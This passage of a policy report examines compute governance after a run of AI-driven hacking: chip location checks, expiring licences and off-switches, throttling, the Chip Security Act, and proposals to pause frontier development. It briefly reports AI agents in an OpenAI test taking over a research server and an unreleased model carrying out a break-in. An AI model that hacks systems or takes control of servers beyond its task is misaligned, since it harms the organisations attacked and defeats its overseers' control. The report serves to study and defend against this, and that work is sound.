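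Building limits could still reduce the risk later, as export controls could, by delaying the training of models that are better at hacking. For this to work, the limits would have to cover most of the places where developers could build. A company that loses a vote in Piqua can look for land elsewhere in Ohio or in another state, and a national moratorium might send some projects abroad. Krueger also considers a moratorium on new data centres insufficient and wants governments to control the chips.

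To help counter hacking, a government could make customer checks a condition of the permit to build a data centre. The operator would have to identify whoever rents its chips, keep records for an agreed period and have staff available at all hours to suspend accounts. New York has up to a year to write its rules and could include such a condition, but it would cover only new sites. Hochul's stated reasons for the pause do not include security.

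## Controls built into the chips

Export licences and building limits give a government little control over chips already in use abroad. An on-chip control is a function in the chip's hardware or firmware (the built-in software that starts and manages the chip) that reports or limits where or how people use the chip. It would stay with the chip wherever it went.

Ansari rates 20 proposed controls on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" controls already have working systems. "Near-term" controls need engineering but no fundamental research. Controls that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and, where sources disagreed, followed the more cautious one. All the currently deployable controls, such as inspections and cloud billing records, work from outside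 the chip.

| Control | What it would show or prevent | Change to the chip | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check in software | That a chip is within some distance of a known place | New software, if the chip can already sign messages | Near-term |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | The same, even if the owner attacks the chip | New security hardware | Requires R&D |
| Licensing in firmware | Full-speed use without a current licence | New firmware on existing security hardware | Requires R&D, but could build on near-term parts |
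| Compute meter | How many operations a chip has performed | A protected counter | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switch | Any use without a current licence | Thousands of small new circuits | Requires R&D |
| Performance throttle | Fast AI work on a suspect chip | Small additions to the memory system | Not rated, as the design is newer |
| Limit on links between chips | Joining chips into a large cluster | New limits on networking | Speculative |

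Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls that require R&D, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use have the feature. A government that ordered such a control in January 2027 could therefore expect wide coverage between mid-2032 and early 2035. If a hacking incident happened this winter, only controls in the first row of the table could help within a year or so.

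### Timing a chip's reply

A location check uses a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. The server also times the round trip, and since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

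maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so for a round trip of 10 milliseconds the limit is

300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious inspector would use 1,500 km, because a radio link can carry a signal at almost the full speed of light.

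Suppose a chip that is meant to be in Malaysia answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, because Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 1,900 km away, too far for a signal to travel there and back in that time. A server in Hanoi would need a much faster reply to rule out China, because Guangzhou is only about 800 km away. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around the server, so an inspector using several servers can narrow the location down to the area where all the circles overlap.

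Slow connections and roundabout routes can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near where it should be, but a slow reply does not prove that somebody has moved it.

Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari relies on, estimated that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and that setting up and running the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. At the $40,000 per chip assumed for Megaspeed, $1 million would buy only 25 chips.

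The weak point is the private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, because the server would then be timing a different machine. An owner can also disconnect the chip, so a regulator needs a rule for chips that stop replying, such as visiting any site where chips have not replied for a month.

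Scher and Thiergart compare location checks with sending inspectors to count the chips and install cameras. Inspectors could start immediately and don't need new technology, but they need access to the building. Location checks don't require that access, and they can reveal only a chip's general area. The two would work well together, since inspectors could concentrate on sites where chips have stopped responding to location checks.

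### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software that can do some of this. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the temperature, power use and condition of a customer's chips. The software can also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. PC Guide says the estimate is about as accurate as one based on an internet address, which is usually enough to identify the country.

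After the Megaspeed scandal, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) based outside the US. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts.

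The operator has to install the software, and a smuggler won't. The requirement will help only if Nvidia compares the chips that report in with the chips it has sold, and somebody looks for the missing ones.

Fleet Intelligence also has a gap with older chips. It can monitor Nvidia's Hopper generation, but its cryptographic check that a chip is genuine works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. The $160 million smuggling case involved two Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, and since January BIS has allowed Nvidia to apply to sell the H200 to China. Brass and Aarne thought the H100's security features could support a signed location check, so the gap may be in Fleet Intelligence rather than in the chip.

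The Chip Security Act would require location checks on controlled chips. Senator Tom Cotton's original bill would give exporters 180 days to add the checks and require licence holders to report chips that had been moved or tampered with (PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*). Stronger protections would follow in a second phase. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The committee's version would also require the Commerce Department to study further methods (Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*).

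The act might not change the chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft accepts three ways of tracking them: inspecting facilities, having companies vouch for the chips' location, or having the chips send a signal. A company's word is much weaker evidence than a timed reply from a chip, so the reliability of the tracking depends on which methods Commerce accepts.

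The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since made its own location tool compulsory for some customers, so the claim that tracking is infeasible is no longer convincing for a basic software check. The objection that it is untested is fairer, at least when owners are trying to cheat.

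*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, said in July 2026 that senators would add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. It was still pending on 3 December. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65%.

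### Licences that expire

A location check reports where a chip is but does not stop it from working. A government could send an "off" signal, but the owner could block it by disconnecting or shielding the chip. Most designs therefore make the chip stop or slow down unless it keeps receiving permission.

The quickest version to build would use firmware. Recent Nvidia chips already contain secret keys from the factory and check their firmware for a valid signature before starting. New firmware could also check for a signed licence with an expiry date. Ansari describes an "offline licensing" scheme by RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. The owner can load each licence as a file, so the chip does not need a permanent internet connection. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar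 way.

Slowing chips to 1% of their normal speed would be close to shutting them down. Frontier training would be infeasible, and the illustrative attack, which takes an eight-chip server between 17 hours and six days, would take between ten weeks and about 20 months if the slowdown applied equally to every part of the job.

Licensing could also use the location check. Brass and Aarne describe region locking, in which a chip stops working if it cannot verify its location. A smuggled chip would then be worth much less, so smugglers would have less reason to buy it.

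Firmware controls are vulnerable because an attacker may need to defeat only one check. The existing security features were designed to protect cloud customers from one another, and they don't protect the chip from an owner with laboratory equipment. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes new hardware for stronger protection, though Petrie co-developed an earlier firmware design and still considers it the fastest option.

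### Off-switches spread across the chip

Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it does not perform its operation.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes this to the authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of governments.
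3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

Disabling a few blocks would gain an attacker very little, because the rest would still spoil the calculation. The attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the working parts beside them. The blocks store only a public key, which can check a licence but not create one, so copying it would not help.

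Nor would saving old licences. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> licences. With nonces of 128 bits, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is

3.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−26</sup>.

Petrie gives a chance ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but it makes no practical difference.

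The blocks would take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical attacks, but even blocks five times the size would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors. The bigger problem is time, since nobody can add these circuits to a finished chip.

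Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Ansari expects most companies to look for flaws in the software, and better-funded groups to attack some chips physically. A government laboratory could probably defeat the controls on any single chip, but doing so for thousands would cost too much. The more serious danger from a state is a flaw planted during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a batch. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that show signs of tampering under inspection, since tamper-proof chips are unrealistic.

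### Slowing AI work instead of stopping it

An off-switch also stops all other work on the chip. With colleagues at Princeton, Ma and Forzani (2026) tested a milder control in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran language models.

A language model first reads its whole input and then writes the answer token by token. Multiplying the delay in the chip's shared cache by eight made writing 80% slower but reading only 3% slower. Cutting the usable cache to an eighth mainly slowed reading. An AI agent reads long logs and writes many commands, so a regulator would probably need at least two of the mechanisms to slow it down reliably.

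Each mechanism needed at most about 10,000 extra flip-flops (circuits that store one bit), a negligible number on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. Ma and Forzani convert the longer figure to about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed, and either is fast enough.

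The tests also included six programs unrelated to language models, such as scientific and graphics software. These mostly slowed down far less than the language models did, although restricting the fast memory inside the processing cores also slowed one scientific program that relies on it. Switching off some of the chip's processing cores, however, slowed almost everything. These results come from a simulator, and no manufacturer has built the mechanisms into a chip.

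An 80% slowdown makes a job take five times as long, so the 17-hour attack would take more than three and a half days and the six-day attack about a month. That would give defenders more time, but a patient attacker would still finish.

Throttling may be most useful in a developer's own data centre. Ma and Forzani designed it partly to restrain an AI agent that has broad access to the machine it runs on and might disable software limits. That concern is reasonable, since OpenAI's agents took over a server in the company's research network. When the monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning on 27 June, staff could have slowed the test while they investigated. They could also have paused it, which would not have required a new chip. Throttling also requires someone to decide first that a job is suspicious, and Ma and Forzani leave that decision to other tools or a trusted authority.

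### Back doors, lost customers and old chips

Nvidia's main objection is that hackers could get in through a control meant for the government. In August 2025 it rejected building remote shut-off features into exported chips, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. It argued that a secret back door is a dangerous weakness whatever its purpose.

This objection to location checks is weak, because the checks can be public and need not let anyone control the chip. A badly written check could still have flaws, but so could any other software that data centres install. Nvidia evidently thinks its own location tool is safe enough to require.

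The objection is much stronger against off-switches, even though Petrie's design is public too. An attacker who stole the authoriser's signing keys could license any chip. Destroying the keys, or keeping the licensing service offline for long enough, could shut down every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals and banks. AI agents that can break into Hugging Face might well be able to attack a licensing service. Petrie suggests keeping backup keys in several places, requiring several parties to approve a licence, and making licences last for days so that a short failure does no harm. These measures would reduce the risk, but a country could still be more exposed to hacking than before.

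A second objection is that foreign customers won't trust chips that Washington can turn off. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote shutdown, because the ability to shut down chips would give a few chip-producing countries power over everyone else's infrastructure. Some designs would require a majority of governments to agree to a shutdown, but nobody has worked out in detail how that would work. Buyers who already worry about American export rules might reasonably choose a slower Chinese chip that can't be shut down remotely.

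Location checks could increase chip sales. According to a July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025), better tracking could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the companies behind a letter of support strongly dispute that tracking would hurt American sales. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried about delays for honest customers but would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. He is only one seller, but his position suggests a sensible bargain in which BIS could decide faster on buyers whose chips report their location.

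Millions of chips are already in use, and software can add location checks to some of them. Scher and Thiergart also describe a separate security processor that could sit beside an existing chip and check what it does. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But someone would have to install it on each machine, and the owner of a smuggled chip would refuse.

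Old chips matter less each year for frontier training because new ones are faster. A B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance of an H100, so in a country with equal numbers of each, the B200s would provide about 70% of the total. But hackers don't need the newest chips, so an old eight-chip server without an off-switch could keep running attacks for years after every new chip had one.

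### What they add after an attack

Investigators may trace an attack to a group of AI chips abroad whose operator refuses to cooperate. If the chips have location checks, the manufacturer could compare their serial numbers with its sales records to find out who bought them and whether they are still in the country where they should be. The checks time a chip's reply to a server, which is not precise enough to lead the police to a building. Even a one-millisecond round trip only shows that the chip is within 150 km of the server. If the chips also needed licences to run, whoever issues the licences could refuse to renew them.

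Refusing to renew a licence stops an attacker only when the current licence expires. If licences last three days and the authoriser decides to refuse renewal at a random point in that period, the attacker keeps the chips for another day and a half on average. By then, the faster version of the illustrative attack would be over. One-hour licences would stop an attacker sooner, but any failure of the licensing service would also quickly stop honest customers from using their chips.

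When chips are rented or a developer is running its own test, asking the operator to stop the job would normally be quicker than using on-chip controls. These controls are most useful when the operator is hostile, or has stolen or smuggled the chips. Even then, investigators must first identify the right machines by other means. A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether someone is using it to hack a bank in France. A licence would be just as valid for the OpenAI test as for any other work, and a thief using a hijacked cloud account would be using chips that the owner had properly licensed.

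The local models in exploit_agent may not have needed data-centre chips. Ansari notes that compute limits tight enough to catch very small models would disrupt much ordinary research and business.

A government that wants on-chip controls after a hacking incident should therefore start with location checks on exported chips, mainly to enforce its export rules. It could judge the checks by the share of exported chips that responded in the past month, and by how many of the chips that did not respond inspectors find where they are supposed to be. An off-switch would be worth developing for the largest clusters, where a shutdown could stop a dangerous training run, but it would be too early to require one, because nobody has built a prototype or shown how to protect the licensing service.

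## Using chips to slow or pause AI development

An off-switch might stop one dangerous training run, but after the hacking of 2026, some people wanted to slow or stop frontier training everywhere. That would require an agreement between rival companies and probably rival countries. A slowdown doesn't have to involve chip controls, and they were not among the explicit demands of the petition that opened the debate.

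### What people asked for

The petition, Pacing the Frontier, came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in July 2026, after what Euronews called a major autonomous hacking scandal (*The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry*, 2026). A saved copy of the list had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The Standard reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed (*Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*).

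The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Chip monitoring could be one of those tools, though the signatories did not say so. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that endorses the petition, stresses that they wanted the means to slow down later and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*, went further and cited the hacking by AI models as a reason for mandatory rules.

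OpenAI had already paused its model training for a while without any new tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later said developers might have to slow down "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden". Fortune (2026) reported that some outside experts thought the episode had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed that assessment by late July.

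The calls became more direct on 12 September, when Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm, including cyberattacks, could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his three-part plan for regulating the industry (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

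Developers could slow capability gains by changing what they do with their models, without anyone controlling their chips. Amodei returned to the subject in November with proposed principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risk of someone misusing a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and testing.

Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) tried to address this by asking the laboratories to negotiate a joint agreement that third parties could verify. The letter said this would add to government action, not replace it.

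Neither the American nor the Chinese government took up the September proposal. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, summed up their reaction as "Washington and Beijing pass". Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also publicly opposed a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay. The US government was willing to hold back particular models, however, which it could do without restricting chips. Parekh writes that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

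Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and to temporarily pause advanced AI development. Krueger says many people dismissed the bill as a messaging exercise, but he expects the next Congress to take a pause more seriously. The public may be receptive. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though the poll did not measure support for chip controls. A government could enforce a pause with fines and court orders, at least against developers in its jurisdiction.

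### Slowing a developer that keeps its chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed four ways to slow a frontier developer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) sets out what an inspector would have to observe for each.

| Method | AI Futures Project's example | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That nobody is training or improving a model |
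| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | What the developer uses its compute for |
| Older research tools | AI research uses models at least nine months old | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk cap | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | Outside assessors' estimate of the risk |

None of these methods limits how many chips a developer owns. The compute floors would leave a developer at most 5% of its compute for capability research (work on stronger models). In the scenario Gan studies, a developer at full speed uses 50% for this research, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Cutting the share from 50% to 5% would therefore slow progress to about a third of its usual pace (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

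Inspectors would need access to the developer's data centres to enforce the floors, since a training run for safety research can look just like one for a stronger model. The risk cap would be hard to apply because nobody knows how to measure a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe precisely.

### The hardwired pause

Krueger and a team of 26 researchers have proposed a "hardwired" pause, in which factories stop making chips that can train AI and instead make inference-only chips that can only run approved models. Governments would also have to find the existing chips, take control of them and replace them. An inference-only chip would not help a secret project train a model, even if it were smuggled.

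The start-up Taalas has already built a similar chip, the HC1, though it did so for speed. A model's weights are built directly into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. The HC1 can't train models, because training adjusts the weights after every step and the chip's weights are fixed. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, at almost 17,000 tokens per second, about 48 times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August.

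The Next Platform (2026) reported that Taalas, which now has 25 employees, spent only $30 million developing the chip. To make a chip for a new model, Taalas changes two of about 100 metal layers, which takes roughly two months (*AI baked into silicon*). Larger models would be harder to put on chips this way. At the same number of parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips, and all of them would become obsolete if a regulator withdrew its approval of the model.

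The HC1 also accepts a low-rank adapter, the small set of added weights described earlier. An adapter can correct a model after the chip is made, but somebody could also train one on an ordinary GPU to make an approved model better at hacking. A regulator could require the chip to check for a signature before loading an adapter, but an owner might defeat that check. A more flexible chip that could load any approved model would be more useful than the HC1, but its weights would be in rewritable memory, so its safety would depend on the same kind of check.

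Inference-only chips would slow a secret project a great deal, but they could help with part of its work, so Krueger's claim that they could not advance the frontier is too strong. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress on algorithms through inference alone. Turning those algorithms into a new model would still require chips that can train.

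### Whether governments could find 99.9% of the chips

Krueger's team estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. That would leave at most about 20,000 of 20.2 million frontier chips outside their control.

The public data fall far short of this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners, so anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

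Governments could do much better than Epoch AI at finding chips, since they can demand sales records, search buildings and pay informants. But the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone is 140,000, seven times the number that could go missing under Krueger's figure. Some of those chips will have broken or turned up in large data centres by the time anyone looks, but finding nearly all of them would require a lot of cooperation from the Chinese government.

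Krueger says the plan would work "without trusting China". That may be true if China admits inspectors, because they could check the chips instead of taking Beijing's word. But China has 1.12 million chips, 5.5% of the total, so if it refuses, the other governments could reach at most 94.5%, not 99.9%. Weighting chips by computing power would probably give a higher share than a simple count, since the fastest chips tend to be in large sites that are easier to find, but it would not remove the problem with China.

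Even 0.1%, or 20,200 H100s, is a lot of compute. In one place, these chips could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under five months, like the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. They would draw about 26 megawatts before cooling, so the site would be hard to hide. The owners could leave the chips scattered and still use them for hacking. At the earlier estimate of 140 to 1,100 chip-hours per attack, they could run about 440 to 3,500 attacks a day.

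### What it would cost

Krueger argues that a hardwired pause would not crash the American economy, because businesses could keep using approved models and factories could keep making other chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that inspectors could stop AI chip production while allowing phone chip production to continue, because the two kinds of chip are noticeably different even when made on the same equipment.

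Krueger is probably right that a pause would leave most current uses of AI intact, but replacing 20.2 million chips at the $40,000 each assumed earlier would cost about $800 billion. Inference-only chips might be much cheaper, and governments could reduce the cost by letting owners keep their GPUs under inspection until they wore out.

In Gan's scenario, a laboratory spends 7.5 months using all its compute for safety research, serving no customers, before it resumes development. Gan estimates that customers would lose 4.1% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The estimate depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, and it leaves out chip makers, builders and investors, who have the most to lose. Karpf notes that Anthropic has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that could not improve its models would presumably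 have trouble reaching that market.

### Checking that nobody cheats

Rival countries are unlikely to stop training unless they can check on one another. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, divided the checking into three tasks, and asked what would happen to each task as dangerous models came to need less compute.

| Task | Main methods | If a dangerous model needs less compute |
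|---|---|---|
| Inspect declared data centres | Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network readings | Still works, but costs more because more sites matter |
| Track new chips | Following each chip from the factory to an approved data centre | Still works until small secret factories become practical |
| Find hidden chips | Sales records, building permits, informants, satellites | Fails first |

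In a declared data centre, inspectors would have continuing access to the chips and could have part of the developer's declared work rerun. For example, a developer might save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The inspectors would pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on a machine they trusted and check whether the result matched the later copy. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could require the operator to switch the chips off. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can always control a site they know about.

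Tracking new chips depends on there being few manufacturers. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026) also cites the bottlenecks in chip supply when discussing how a pause could work. Governments would normally refuse any transfer of chips to a site outside the agreement. Once this system worked, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before it began.

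The search for hidden data centres is the weakest part of enforcing a slowdown or pause. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, which at 40% of their peak speed would take a month to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and about nine and a half months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. A hidden site just below the satellite limit could therefore train a model that American state laws would treat as frontier, given most of a year.

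Informants might well expose a project that long, since it would need engineers, electricians and a lot of equipment. A smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer records. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals gave more attention to inspecting declared sites than to finding hidden ones, although finding hidden sites seems to need more attention.

Governments may also resist inspection for reasons unrelated to cheating. Barnett notes that some keep AI chips in sensitive military data centres and may not want rivals inside. Governments might also stockpile chips before an agreement starts, to use after everyone else stops. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Better monitoring tools would ease military officials' concerns only if they showed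 what the chips were doing without exposing the secrets on them.

### Why cheating gets faster during a pause

Inspectors have to catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months.

If the rival secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. This is longer than its six-month lag because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and fewer of those are left to learn as it catches up. Two years into the pause, the rival has 16 times as much compute and can catch up in 5.74 months.

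The effect on inspections is easy to see in a simpler example. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project each month. Their chance of finding it before the rival catches up is

1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup> ≈ 72% at the start, and 1 − 0.9<sup>5.74</sup> ≈ 45% after two years.

To get back to 72%, they would need a 20% chance each month, which might mean roughly twice as many inspections. In Gan's scenario, an agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

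The agreement could last 31.8 months instead of 18.9 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the original 18.9 months to 25.5 by making cooperation more valuable. The AI Futures Project's own plan has the US and China pausing from 2035 to 2040, which is far longer than any of these periods.

The dates are not forecasts, because Gan assumes what each country gains from cooperating and takes other inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. A rival with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so a different guess about China's chips could rule out the agreement from the start.

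The general point that a growing stock of training chips makes cheating quicker is more reliable than the numbers. It favours the hardwired pause over one that lets companies keep buying GPUs. If factories stopped making chips that can train, a cheat's training compute would stay about level, so inspectors would not have to work faster every year. Better algorithms could still speed up cheating.

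### A jump when the pause ends

Chips that pile up during a pause could also cause a burst of progress afterwards, a problem known as compute overhang. Gan's other paper, on risk ceilings, gives a way to estimate the overhang. A laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it could follow its original path using one-eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. Gan suggests using the freed compute for safety research.

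But a laboratory trying to make up for lost time might go back to using half. It would then have four times the research compute it had planned, and research would go twice as fast at each stage. Gan's scenario covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months without a pause. On the same assumptions, the time it takes after a pause works out as

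months = 12 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1.83 ÷ 2<sup>years paused</sup>).

A one-year pause shortens the 18 months to about 11, and a five-year pause shortens them to one. The five-year result is extreme, since it requires compute to grow 1,024-fold, and customers to pay for all those chips, while nobody may use them to train a better model. Even the one-year result is a reason to settle the rules for restarting before a pause begins, for instance by limiting the share of compute that can go to capability research. A hardwired pause would reduce the problem, because developers could not use the new chips for training when it ended.

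### Whether waiting makes a pause impossible

Amodei and the petition's signatories want more time to deal with the risks. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that governments may also run out of time to set up a pause, because more chips could end up where nobody can track them and the supply chain could spread to more manufacturers. Barnett thinks gains in algorithmic efficiency are almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn a better training method.

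Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An eight-chip server can perform about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year, a thousandth of what a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run needs. If progress continued at a constant rate, training that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would come within the server's reach in a little over six years at the slow rate, or about 20 months at the fast one. Memory limits might delay this, but a training ban based on large clusters would eventually stop working.

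Barnett therefore thinks a pause of more than a few months would need restrictions on AI research as well as chips. Governments would have to decide which algorithms people may study, and perhaps interview researchers about their work. This would be much more intrusive than counting GPUs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors would have to stop people from using existing models to do the forbidden research, which would mean monitoring virtually all the relevant clusters because inference needs relatively few chips.

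A dangerous model would be even harder to control after training. The weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government could delete its copy but could not prove that no others existed. This strengthens the case for preparing early, but does not justify pausing now. A registry of new chips would be useful for export controls anyway, and it would keep a later pause possible while costing much less than stopping training now.

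### What a pause would do about hacking

An unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing carried out most of the July break-in, so a pause early enough to stop that model's training might have prevented it. A pause starting now would limit how good future models become at hacking, but existing models would stay in use. Barnett's plan explicitly permits inference on them because they are not considered catastrophically dangerous, even though some have already broken into companies.

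Attackers could also get more out of those models by giving them better tools, letting them work longer or fine-tuning them, none of which needs a frontier training run. If a pause applied only above a high compute threshold, developers of open-weight models could keep catching up with the companies that had paused. A criminal running models on a private server might therefore get better models for several more years while OpenAI and Anthropic made no progress.

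Replacing GPUs with inference-only chips would not stop an attack by an approved model. A single HC1 could generate the illustrative attack's billion tokens in about 16 hours. Its small model is probably too weak for a serious break-in, but a chip built for a stronger model would not have that limitation. Regulators would have to test how well a model hacks before approving it, and would face the same disputes over inference budgets and tools as under the laws described earlier.

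A government could try to stop attacks that use self-hosted models by collecting every old GPU, including those in single servers. But searches are least likely to find single servers, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse consumer graphics cards, some of which can also run small models.

Slowing or pausing AI development would mainly give defenders time. If new models stopped finding new kinds of flaw every few months, software makers could fix the ones that existing models can find. But defenders would also have to do without better models, so they would gain only if they used the current ones faster than attackers did. That seems plausible for a large cloud company with its own security staff, but less so for a hospital that takes months to install a patch.

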